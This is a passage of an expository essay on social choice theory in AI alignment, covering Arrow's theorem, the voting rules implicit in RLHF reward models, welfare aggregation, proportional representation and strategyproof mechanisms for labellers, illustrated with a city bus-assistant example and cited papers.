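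Bachmann and colleagues propose a simple test of whether stakeholder input improves a system's output. A tester runs the system once with people's stated preferences and once without them, and asks which output those people would prefer. If they would all prefer the output produced without their preferences, the consultation has made things worse. Bachmann and colleagues don't say who should count as a stakeholder, which they expect to vary from case to case. They want the weight given to each group to be decided democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers, since some groups may deserve more weight than others at a given stage. Their model doesn't count the company that builds the system as a stakeholder, because the company ultimately decides what the system does.

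## If everyone answered truthfully, would their answers settle a single objective?

Suppose the city's bus system also answers questions, and a resident asks whether it is safe to walk home from a stop at two in the morning. Reply A gives the street's crime figures and the best-lit route. Reply B gives the same route and a short warning. Reply C gives only the number of a taxi firm. Three residents rank the replies A, B, C, from best to worst. Two others find the crime figures needlessly frightening and rank the replies B, C, A. All five have thought about it and answer honestly.

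Under majority voting A wins, because it beats each of the other replies by three votes to two. The Borda rule from the food study gives A 6 points (two for each first place and one for each second), B 7 and C 2, so B wins. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters in which three established rules pick three different winners. Four voters rank the options A > B > C, four A > C > B, nine B > C > A, four C > A > B, and two C > B > A. The Borda rule picks C. Instant-runoff voting first eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and then picks A over B by 12 votes to 11. The majority preferences form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A rule called ranked pairs breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, A's over B, so B wins.

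### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether some better rule could avoid these troubles. In 1951 he proved that no rule can meet a short list of conditions, each of which seems modest. In the form now standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) uses, they are:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings (unrestricted domain).
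- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle (social ordering).
- If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y (weak Pareto).
- There is no person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want (nondictatorship).
- The collective ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

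If there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule that works from rankings meets all five conditions. Majority voting can produce cycles, so it does not always produce a ranking. The Borda rule fails independence. Suppose the two residents who prefer B decide that the taxi number is even worse than the crime figures, and change their ranking to B, A, C. A now gets 8 points and B still gets 7, so A wins, although nobody has changed how they rank A against B.

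The theorem shows that each rule breaks a condition for some possible set of rankings, but the rankings people actually hold may not cause a violation, so collective decisions need not be arbitrary. If discussion makes preferences single-peaked, for example, majority voting among an odd number of people gives a consistent ranking.

A designer can also drop a condition. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a rule must give up independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. This makes some sense, because a resident who ranks C between B and A probably dislikes A more than one who ranks A second. But this is only a guess about strength of feeling, and Arrow left out direct information about strength because he thought it meaningless to add different people's utilities.

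### The voting rule inside a reward model

Developers rarely choose any of these rules deliberately. As *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) points out, fitting the reward model does the combining in RLHF, and the wording of the principles does it in constitutional AI. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which rule RLHF applies. They proved that when developers pool comparisons without regard to who made them, the fitted scores rank options by Borda count:

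r(a) > r(b) exactly when BC(a) > BC(b)

Here BC(a) is the average probability that option a wins a comparison with another option. The theorem assumes that developers have unlimited comparisons, that they draw the pairs uniformly at random, and that the reward model can give each option any score.

The best-fitting scores correctly predict each option's average win rate, but not the result for every pair. A higher score raises an option's predicted chance against every opponent, so the option with the higher average win rate must have the higher score. For the five residents, the Bradley–Terry formula gives B a score of about 1.55, A about 1.24 and C zero. The model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but A actually wins 60% of those comparisons. Training a system to maximise this reward pushes it towards B.

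Minor decisions about the data can reverse this. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, report that many developers first replace conflicting answers about a pair with the majority's answer. The scores then follow Copeland's rule, which ranks A first because it wins both its contests. Near-duplicates can also put A ahead. If the developers had collected four versions of A, and the residents were indifferent between them, each version would win 13.5 of its 25 comparisons (counting a tie as half) and B only 13. Developers can give less weight to replies that resemble many others, but they then have to decide which replies count as similar.

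Borda may be a reasonable rule, since it favours options that most people find acceptable, and B is nobody's last choice. Critics complain that it rewards blandness. It can also choose badly when a minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the students come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for poorer students. If 80% of the students lose 1 unit from seeing the information and 20% gain 50, showing it produces an average benefit of 9.2 units, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out.

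They prove that pooled comparisons do rank options by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet that condition, because opinions differ far more about the grant than about other content. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons.

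Their experiment used a public dataset in which some labellers had judged which reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful reply higher in 4% of cases, and one trained on the pooled data did so in 25%. Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each reply and judged replies by the low end of the range. This cut the rate to 13% but slightly reduced accuracy on helpfulness. Developers can use the range to see where people disagree, but using its low end is a further choice about how to treat that disagreement.

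### Unanimous preferences that a reward model can reverse

When each option can be given any score, the reward model at least preserves unanimous preferences. All five residents prefer B to C, and B scores higher. But a working reward model has to score replies that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which a score is a weighted sum of known features. It assumes that each person's ranking also comes from such a sum and that developers know the complete rankings.

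They proved that Bradley–Terry fitting can then violate two axioms, and that so can a broad class of methods that minimise a convex penalty. The first axiom, Pareto optimality, requires the scores to respect unanimous preferences. The second, pairwise majority consistency, requires the scores to match the majority's ranking whenever the majority's preferences on all pairs form a single ranking that some weighted sum can produce.

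A simplified version of their construction shows how a unanimous preference gets lost. Suppose 60% of people like long replies and care three times as much about warmth, while 40% like short replies and don't care about warmth. They compare every possible pair among four replies: a short, neutral one and three others. Relative to the neutral reply, one of the others is 2 units longer and 1 unit warmer, another is 1 unit longer and 1 unit warmer, and the last is 0.02 units shorter and 0.01 units warmer. Everybody prefers this last reply to the neutral one, the majority for its warmth and the minority for its brevity. The fitted weights are about 0.17 for length and 0.16 for warmth, which gives it the lower score:

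−0.02 × 0.17 + 0.01 × 0.16 ≈ −0.002

The two replies are so alike that reversing them hardly affects the total penalty, so the comparisons between very different replies determine the weights.

The error here is tiny, and the theorem shows that such cases exist, not that they are common. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. But more data would not remove the error, because the theorem already assumes complete rankings. They designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the options that a weighted sum can put there without overriding a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most majority wins. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that also handles incomplete rankings and majority cycles, and violates the two axioms less often than Bradley–Terry does.

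### Adding up welfare

None of these axioms can tell the city whether two residents' dislike of A outweighs three residents' preference for it. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, proved a theorem that takes strength of preference into account. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state it with three premises. What is good for each person follows expected utility theory, which means that one can rank risky prospects by the probability-weighted average of numerical utilities. What is good overall follows the same theory. Finally, a prospect that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better for someone. It follows that overall value is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

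W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the addition with two gambles. In one, a coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob both get a fruit they like or both get the one they like least. In the other, exactly one of them gets a fruit they like, and the coin decides who. In both gambles, Ann and Bob each have a 50% chance of getting a fruit they like, so the gambles must be equally good overall. Pleasing both people at once therefore counts for as much as pleasing each of them separately.

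A designer can measure each person's utilities by asking them to compare gambles with certain outcomes. If a resident is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C, then B is worth 0.9 to her on a scale where A is 1 and C is 0. Suppose all three residents who prefer A value B this way, while the other two value B at 1 and A at 0. With equal weights, B scores 4.7 and A scores 3. If B were worth only 0.1 to the three, everyone's rankings would be the same, but B would score 2.3 and lose.

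These scales run from 0 to 1 for everyone, but the theorem doesn't establish that the distance means the same to each person. In the second case, B wins if each of the two residents counts for more than 1.35 times as much as each of the three. Choosing such weights requires comparing how much is at stake for different people, which Arrow refused to do. Amartya Sen later showed that measuring each person's utility doesn't escape Arrow's result if the scales can't be compared. Harsanyi thought that whether the weights have an objective basis depends on how much factual information there is about the individuals.

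Sen also objected that Harsanyi had only found a way to write an evaluation as a sum, since the numbers that describe someone's attitude to risk may not measure how well her life goes. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) reply by starting from a separate utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes. They prove that anyone who accepts Harsanyi's conditions must judge by a weighted version of that utilitarian sum, but their proof does not determine the weights.

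Other critics reject a premise. If two districts have equal claims to one bus, an equally weighted sum ranks tossing a coin for it no higher than giving it to the first district. The economist Peter Diamond objected that a coin toss is fairer.

Weighted sums also have a technical advantage. Because only differences between scores matter, many sets of scores fit the same comparisons. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), a weighted sum, possibly with a constant added, is the only way of combining people's scores that always leads to the same best policy whichever set the developer uses.

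### How far can comparisons fall short of average welfare?

A designer who accepts average welfare as the standard can still use a voting rule to pursue it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against confusing the rule a system uses with the social goal it serves, and suggest choosing whichever rule best serves that goal with the information available. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how well some rules do by this standard. It assumes that each person's utility for each reply lies between 0 and 1, that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with the same reliability β, and that developers have unlimited comparisons for a single prompt.

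If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below this level when there are many possible replies:

(β / 2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 2.5 when β is 5, so in the worst case people get about 40% of the average welfare they could have had. For example, suppose 20% of people get a utility of 1 from one special reply and nothing from the rest, while the other 80% get 0.1 from every reply except that one. The minority almost always chooses the special reply, but the majority has little at stake and rejects it only 62% of the time. Every comparison comes out about even, so the pooled data don't show which reply is special, even though its average utility is 0.20 and that of each other reply is 0.08.

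The worst case is finite because people who barely care choose almost at random, so inconsistent choices are a sign of weak preferences. The earlier examples of distortion lack this sign because voters in them always choose the option they prefer, even when they prefer it only slightly.

Standard RLHF doesn't achieve the best possible guarantee. If training can move the system any distance from its starting point, the worst-case distortion for large β is at least about β, twice the best possible. Developers normally limit this distance, and the worst-case distortion then grows exponentially with β. The scores fit common comparisons at the expense of rare ones, and a system kept close to its starting point may have to choose between two replies that people seldom compared directly.

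An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum with or without the limit. It looks for a mix of replies that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons, without using the scores.

These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't estimate how much welfare is lost with existing chatbots. Recording who made each comparison might help more than collecting more anonymous ones. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person can reveal the mix of preferences in the population. A designer could then maximise average welfare, or a measure that prioritises people who are doing badly.

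### Giving each group its share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object to winner-take-all outcomes. If 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% prefer another, Nash learning produces a system that always gives the first reply. RLHF does the same when nothing limits how far training can move the system from its starting point. They propose that a system's probability of giving a reply should not fall too far below the share of people who rank it first.

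Pooled comparisons don't reveal these shares exactly, because different populations can produce the same results. But if people answer according to fixed rankings, everyone who ranks a reply first chooses it in every comparison that includes it, so its share can't exceed the lowest percentage it gets against any rival. Kim and colleagues set each reply's probability in proportion to this upper limit. For the five residents, the limits are 60% for A, 40% for B and zero for C, so the system gives reply A 60% of the time and B 40%, which happens to match the true shares.

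Kim and colleagues prove that no method can both guarantee proportionality and always choose an option that beats every other by a majority. They tested their proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The film that RLHF chose won 78% of comparisons with a random film, but some people's favourites never appeared. The proportional method's choices won only 60%, but on average even the worst-represented group got about half of its proportional share.

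This suits a system that recommends films many times a day. It suits medical advice less well, because a patient who asks once shouldn't get a reply that most people consider worse just because it was the minority's turn. And a city can't run 60% of one timetable and 40% of another on the same night. The method also counts only first choices, so B gets no credit for being acceptable to everyone.

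### Which questions should people vote on?

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to use social choice theory to decide whom to ask, what form the answers should take and how to combine them. They expect this to make systems fairer, more accurate about facts and more widely accepted than improvised methods would. *Position: Alignment Needs Rule-Class Routing Before Preference Learning* (2026) replies that developers should first decide which rules are suitable for aggregation. It reserves aggregation for public prohibitions that people largely agree on. Where people reasonably disagree, it recommends defaults that users can change. Rules that protect rights or vulnerable users would be fixed constraints, with a way to appeal.

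The paper cites Arrow's theorem in support, but Arrow's conditions include independence, which many people would willingly drop. A result Sen published in 1970 gives stronger support. In his example, a prude and a libertine have one copy of a scandalous novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it herself than leave it unread. If each has the final say over their own reading, nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it, and the libertine reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both prefer the prude reading it to the libertine reading it, which completes a cycle. A rule that always respects unanimous preferences therefore can't also guarantee people the final say over even one private matter each.

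The proposal works well for the question about walking home, because the five residents don't need a collective ranking of the replies if each can choose whether to see crime figures. A limit on how long drivers may work could be a constraint that no majority of passengers can vote away. The timetable is harder because residents reasonably disagree about it and can't each have their own, so the city still needs a rule for combining their preferences.

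Someone also has to decide which rules belong in which class. The paper calls this an institutional decision and recommends that designers state who has authority to make it. A supporter of Conitzer and colleagues could reply that residents who disagree about the timetable will probably disagree about that too, and would need a collective procedure to settle it.

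## How can people be given reason to report their preferences truthfully?

Suppose the city's assistant has a setting, from 0 to 100, for how readily it mentions crime when somebody asks about walking home. One resident wants it at 20, another at 40 and a third at 90. If the city uses the mean of their answers and everyone is honest, it chooses 50. The first resident can move the setting closer to 20 by answering 0, which lowers the mean to about 43.

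If the city uses the median instead, honest answers give a setting of 40 and nobody gains by lying. The first resident wants a lower setting, but any answer below 40 leaves the median where it is, and an answer above 40 raises it. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the third resident, who wants a higher setting, and the second already has what she wants. None of them needs to guess what the others will say. This holds as long as their preferences are single-peaked around their ideal settings.

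However, the median ignores how much people care. It would stay at 40 even if the third resident had been attacked on the way home and cared a hundred times as much as the other two. The city can shift the result by adding fixed answers of its own before taking the median. With two extra answers of 100, for example, the median becomes 90. The rule is still strategyproof, but the city has decided in advance to favour people who want more warnings.

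### Exaggerating on people's behalf

Under the mean, the residents would eventually stop changing their false answers. The first resident answers 0, the third answers 100, and the second answers 20, which makes the mean 40. Nobody can then gain by changing only their own answer. Now suppose the residents tell the city their true ideals, and a computer works out these exaggerated answers for them and takes the mean. They have no reason to lie to the computer, since it already exaggerates for each of them as effectively as possible.

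The philosopher Allan Gibbard and several economists developed the revelation principle in the 1970s. Under this principle, if a procedure leads to some outcome in equilibrium, another procedure can reach the same outcome by asking people directly for their preferences, with honest answers as an equilibrium. A designer can therefore limit her search to procedures that reward honesty. If none of those delivers the result she wants, a more indirect questionnaire won't either. However, the direct procedure may still have other equilibria in which people lie. People also have to know what they want and trust that the procedure will be run as announced.

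### Why most voting rules reward some lies

The median works because the settings lie along a line. Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that honesty is much harder to secure without such a structure. Suppose a rule uses people's rankings, and no element of chance, to pick one winner. If at least three options can win and people may rank the options in any order, the rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which the same person's favourite always wins.

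In the vote on the three replies about walking home, for example, B won under the Borda rule by 7 points to 6. If one of A's three supporters falsely ranks B last, A and B tie at 6. If two of them do so, A wins by 6 points to 5. Such opportunities don't arise in every vote, and people need a fairly good idea of how others will vote to exploit them. But a designer who wants to remove them all without appointing a dictator has to give up one of the theorem's assumptions:

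| Way out | Assumption it gives up |
|---|---|
| Majority vote between two options | At least three options can win |
| Median of people's answers | People may rank the options in any order |
| Random dictatorship, which draws one person by lot and adopts their favourite | The rule doesn't use chance |
| Charging people for their effect on others | The rule works from rankings alone |

Charging people restricts their preferences too, because it assumes that everyone would rather pay less.

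### The Clarke tax

The city is considering a bus route down a quiet street. The route is worth 30 dollars to one resident and 20 to another, while a third would pay 40 to avoid it. Under a scheme that the economist Edward Clarke proposed in 1971, each of them reports an amount, and the city adopts the route if the total is positive. Here the total is +10, so the city adopts it. Each resident then pays whatever their report cost the other two:

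| Resident | Value of the route | Total value to the other two | Payment | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +30 | −20 | 20 | +10 |
| Second | +20 | −10 | 10 | +10 |
| Third | −40 | +50 | 0 | −40 |

The other two residents' reports total −20, so without the first resident the city would have rejected the route. Her report therefore leaves them 20 worse off, and she pays that amount. The second resident pays 10 for the same reason. The third pays nothing because the city would have adopted the route without him.

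The first resident can't change her price, since it depends only on what the other two report. Her own report only decides whether she gets the route at that price. The route is worth 30 to her and the price is 20, so she wants it, and she gets it by reporting honestly. If it were worth only 15, she could still get it by reporting 30, but she would pay 20 for something worth 15. The third resident could block the route by claiming a loss of more than 50, but he would then pay 50 to avoid a loss of 40. None of them can do better by lying, whatever the others report.

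One objection is that the route brings the three residents a total benefit of 10, but they pay the city 30, so together they end up 20 worse off than if it had done nothing. Returning the money would undermine the incentive to report truthfully. If the city shared it equally, the third resident would receive 10 after an honest report but 16 if he claimed a loss of 49, because his claim would raise the others' payments to 29 and 19. Economists have proved that, in general, no scheme can always choose the option with the highest total value, make honest reporting best for everyone and balance its budget. In a large group the payments are often small, because few people's reports change the result.

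The tax also measures strength of preference in dollars. The first resident may report 30 because she is rich, even though the route is only slightly convenient for her, while 40 may be all the third resident can afford to protect his sleep. He also gets no compensation, and offering him some would give him a reason to exaggerate his loss.

The scheme protects against individual lies but not coordinated ones. The first two residents could agree to report 100 dollars each, even if the route were worth only 5 dollars to them. Either report would be enough to outweigh the third resident's 40, so neither resident would change the result alone and neither would pay anything. A resident who registered under two names could do the same without an accomplice.

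Quadratic voting is a simpler way to let people express how much they care. The cost in credits is the square of the number of votes, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. The cost of an extra vote rises roughly in proportion to the number already bought, so a person who cares three times as much buys about three times as many votes. This assumes that everyone thinks an extra vote is equally likely to change the result, and even then the votes only approximately reflect people's true preferences. If people buy credits with money, the objection about wealth applies again. The city could instead give everyone the same number of credits to spread over several questions, but people would then spend fewer on questions they expected to win anyway. People can also gain by colluding, because ten votes cost one person 100 credits but cost two people who cast five each a total of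 50.

### Labellers who want to steer the system

RLHF has no payments of this kind, and labellers who care about the result can influence it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labellers and two features, say detail and warmth. The first labeller cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. Reply A scores 0.5 on both features, and reply B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both labellers are honest, a method that maximises total welfare picks A, which gives a total of 1 against 0.75 for B.

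If the first labeller answers as though she disliked warmth as much as she likes detail, A's reported total falls to 0.5 and the method picks B. Her benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but the true total falls from 1 to 0.75. In other cases, one labeller can destroy almost all of the available welfare by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody but is plentiful in the reply he wants. MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to help the worst-off labeller instead of maximising the total, can be manipulated with similar lies.

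Preventing every such lie can reduce welfare even more. Suppose ten labellers each have a different favourite reply, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. They all share a second choice worth nearly 1 to each of them, so choosing it gives a total of almost 10. If one labeller is a dictator, whose favourite always wins, the total is only about 1. Choosing the dictator by lot doesn't help, because every labeller's favourite gives about the same total. Gibbard proved that a strategyproof lottery can combine dictators only with rules that each choose between two fixed options, and if there are many replies, those rules will usually miss the shared second choice. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare.

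To get a better result, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs method assumes that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the system can raise or lower the average amount of each feature independently of the others. The method first uses maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) to fit a separate set of weights to each labeller's comparisons, and puts a margin of error around each estimate. It then takes the median weight on each feature across the labellers. Because the estimates are uncertain, many sets of medians are possible, and the method picks the behaviour whose worst result across all of them is best.

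Using the median removes the reason to exaggerate, as it does in the vote on crime warnings. If most labellers dislike warmth, the median weight on it is negative. A labeller who likes warmth can't change this by claiming to like it more, because their weight is already positive. When the estimates are exact, the system sets each feature to its maximum or minimum according to the sign of its median weight, which amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

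In practice the estimates contain errors, which can change the sign of a median, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that what a labeller can gain by lying is at most proportional to:

κ · √(d/n)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each labeller makes, and κ is larger when those comparisons cover the system's possible behaviour poorly. The formula leaves out logarithmic terms. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the limit.

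Using the median also reduces average welfare, by at most the order of √(d/k) + k√(d/n) if the comparisons cover the best behaviour well. If the number of labellers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing. The first term shrinks with more labellers on the assumption that the median approaches the average, which happens when opinions are spread evenly around the average but not when they are lopsided. In the Pell Grant example, the median would stay at a loss of 1 unit however many students took part, although the average was a gain of 9.2.

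The assumption that features are independent is also demanding. It fails in the example of replies A and B, where getting more detail means accepting less warmth. It would often fail for real text too, since more detailed replies are usually longer.

### Charging groups that share a model

In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply payments to groups, such as the hospitals of one city, that share the cost of training a model. Each group reports a reward model and its size. The provider maximises the total reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If no group pays for its influence, lying usually helps. For example, a group that sees some value in every reply can understate the value of its least favourite. Sun and colleagues prove that such a group, unless it values all replies equally, always has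 a lie that serves it better than the truth, whatever the other groups report.

The payment rule extends the Clarke tax. Each group pays the difference between what the other groups would get from a model trained without that group and what they get from the shared model, after counting the penalty. The provider therefore has to train an extra model for every group, so ten groups need eleven training runs. It could save money by replacing the extra models with copies saved during the main run, but the guarantee of honesty would no longer be strict. Stopping the extra runs early keeps the guarantee, but the provider may owe some groups money.

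Sun and colleagues tested the scheme on Llama 2, a language model from Meta, with two invented groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless replies and the other wanted funny ones. Without payments, a group could gain by overstating its size or exaggerating how its preferences differed from the other group's, but with payments it did best by reporting honestly in every case tested. The tests covered only these two kinds of lie, and the provider chose from a small set of blended models instead of training a new one for each report.

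*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews methods that train a neural network to set allocations and payments, with a penalty whenever a search finds a profitable lie. If the search is weak, the network can appear to reward honesty during training but still be open to lies that a more thorough search would have found.

Hospitals that already share the cost of training may accept such a bill. Payments are harder to justify for a public assistant, because charging residents for influence would favour the wealthy, as with the bus route. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they think they are often impractical.

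### Describing a system by what it delivers

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, leave aside the problem of estimating preferences from noisy comparisons. Their paper, from August 2026, asks which strategyproof rules exist once each person has reported a list of weights on the features of a reply. It describes a system by its impact vector, which records how much more of each feature the system delivers, on average, than a coin toss between the replies on offer:

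ψ(θ) = average over questions of α · (σ(α·θ) − ½)

For each question, α lists the differences in features between two possible replies, and θ lists the weight the system gives each feature. As in the Bradley–Terry formula, σ turns the weighted difference α·θ into the probability that the system picks the first reply.

For example, suppose half the questions are about routes and half are complaints. On routes, one reply has 2 more units of detail and 1 less unit of warmth than the other, and the system picks it 90% of the time. On complaints, one reply is 2 units warmer and otherwise the same, and the system picks it 60% of the time. Compared with a coin toss, the impact on detail is 0.5 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, and the impact on warmth is 0.5 × (0.1 × 2 − 0.4 × 1) = −0.1. A person who values both features equally gains 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A person who values warmth five times as much as detail gets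 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so a coin toss would serve her better.

Each person's welfare is the sum of the entries in the impact vector, each multiplied by that person's weight for it, so welfare is linear in the impact. If one system's impact is halfway between those of two others, each person's welfare under it is halfway between their welfare under the other two. Welfare isn't linear in the system's weights, because doubling them pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1 without doubling anyone's gain.

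Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, and that each impact inside it can be produced by some setting of the system's parameters. Maximising total welfare then means finding the point of the shape furthest in the direction of people's average preference weights. That point is on the edge, where the system always gives the same reply to a given question, and a real model can only approach it.

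### Votes on questions and dictators by lot

Under a strategyproof rule, each person faces a menu of impacts that depends only on other people's reports, and the rule gives them their favourite from the menu. In the earlier median example, the other two residents' answers gave the first resident a menu of every setting from 40 to 90, and she got 40. Under the Clarke tax, her menu was the bus route for 20 dollars or no route and no charge.

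Voting by issues is one family of such rules. The result for each question depends only on which reply each person's weights favour, and more votes for a reply never make the system less likely to give it. Simple majority voting is one version. Exaggerating a preference achieves nothing because its strength doesn't affect the result. People also can't gain by giving way on one question to win another, because each question has its own vote and contributes separately to a person's welfare.

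Random dictatorship belongs to this family. The designer fixes each person's chance of selection in advance, and the system behaves as the selected person would wish. The system can also draw a new person for every question. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the designer doesn't need to run this lottery, because a single model can give everyone the same average welfare, or come as close as the designer likes, without matching the lottery on each question.

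Random dictatorship can cause an unlimited loss of welfare. Suppose one resident gains 1,000 units if the assistant gives reply A instead of B, and 99 others each gain 1 unit if it gives B. If each resident is equally likely to be chosen, random dictatorship gives A only 1% of the time. Compared with a coin toss, always giving A would raise total welfare by about 450 units, whereas random dictatorship lowers it by about 441. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every random dictatorship has an unbounded worst-case distortion, unless the designer's measure of welfare counts only one person. The 1/k limit for ten labellers was less severe because everyone's favourite was worth the same amount.

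### When ordinary RLHF is strategyproof

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that standard RLHF with pooled comparisons has the same impact as answering each question by picking a labeller at random and following that person's choice, if the training questions match the ones the system later receives. If labellers also always choose the reply they prefer, RLHF is equivalent to voting by issues and is therefore strategyproof. If each labeller also supplies the same share of the comparisons on every question, it is equivalent to a random dictatorship.

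Real labellers don't always give the same answer to the same question, which lets them manipulate the result by answering more consistently. A labeller who only slightly prefers one reply gains influence by picking it every time, because the system treats her consistency as a sign of a stronger preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under the Bradley–Terry formula a labeller always gains by exaggerating further, so there is no optimal amount of exaggeration. The possible gain is small if labellers are already nearly certain on every question.

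The equivalence also depends on how the system uses its scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that it chooses between two replies at random, using the fitted probabilities, so a reply that 60% of labellers prefer wins only part of the time. A system that always gives the highest-scoring of several replies is closer to the Borda vote, where A's supporters gained by ranking B last.

### Limits on harm and the evidence from four datasets

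Wojtowicz and colleagues let a designer who cares about more than honesty and total welfare set a floor below which nobody's welfare may fall. She might require, for instance, that nobody does worse than under a coin toss or a random dictatorship. She could also limit each person's loss to 5% of the most they could have gained, or set the floor as high as possible for the worst-off person. Because welfare is linear in the impact, each floor makes a straight cut through the set of possible impacts. The best remaining system is the one that would maximise total welfare if the people held at the floor counted for more.

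These floors bring back a reason to lie. A person who reports a severe harm gets extra weight, so people who are doing tolerably well can gain by claiming to be near the floor. The voting rules avoid this by ignoring strength of preference, but then they can't give extra weight to a severe harm that somebody reports honestly.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the rules to choices that real people had made about kidney patients, donated food, chatbot replies and trolley problems, in which one must decide whom a vehicle should spare. The food data came from the Pittsburgh charity study. For each dataset they calculated how much welfare a random dictatorship with equal chances would lose compared with the best possible total:

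| Dataset | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot replies | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The margin is the difference between the shares of people on the two sides of a question. A margin of 0.66 means a split of about 83 to 17, and 0.41 means about 70 to 30. The loss was larger where people were more evenly divided. None of the datasets came close to the worst case, but two fifths of the achievable welfare on trolley problems is still a lot to give up for truthful reports.

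The chatbot data covered 2,387 people. Maximising total welfare, standard RLHF and random dictatorship each left some of them worse off than a coin toss would have. The floors removed these harms but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of this loss came from protecting a small number of people. When people's choices were nearly certain, random dictatorship spread welfare most evenly in all four datasets.

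The calculations assume that everyone answers honestly, so they measure what is lost by using a strategyproof rule but not how much lying it would prevent. In one version of the paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote that misreporting is not yet a major problem for chatbots. They expect it to matter more as algorithms make decisions with higher stakes for the people affected.

### What depends on linear preferences

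All these results about impact assume that a person's welfare is a weighted sum of features. Without that assumption, a single list of average features no longer determines how well each person does. But the features can be complicated. For example, if the tenth year of life that a transplant adds is worth less than the first, the designer can add the square of the number of years as another feature and keep the same method.

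Wojtowicz and colleagues tested how much such squared terms matter. Including them improved predictions of people's choices on both measures only in the kidney data, where accuracy rose from 87.8% to 89.1%. Treating preferences there as linear in the original features reduced welfare by about 1%. In the other three datasets the estimated loss was at most 4%, although with fewer answers from each person the more complicated models tended to fit noise.

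These tests can't detect a feature that nobody recorded. If the data leave out noise, a resident who wants to sleep can't report how much weight he gives it, and the floor set for him doesn't protect his sleep. The method also needs a reasonable estimate of which questions people will ask once the system is in use.

Adding up welfare question by question is a further restriction. A resident may want the assistant to give the same advice to everyone who asks about the same street, whatever that advice is. Features of individual replies can't capture this preference, and a system that varies its answers to reflect different people's views won't satisfy it. He may also have a reason to vote against his preferred reply to one question so that the chosen reply matches the likely answer to another, which means voting by issues is no longer strategyproof for him.

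## How can preferences be measured when people hide them or have not yet formed them?

A strategyproof rule would not help a woman who hides her support for a bus stop beside a hostel, and she may not trust the city's promise to keep her answer confidential. Survey researchers have therefore designed questions whose answers reveal much about a group but little about any one member. This approach is for people who already have a preference to hide. A resident who has never thought about how far he would walk to a bus needs a different method, and it is harder to say what it would mean to measure his preference correctly.

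### A survey that adds its own noise

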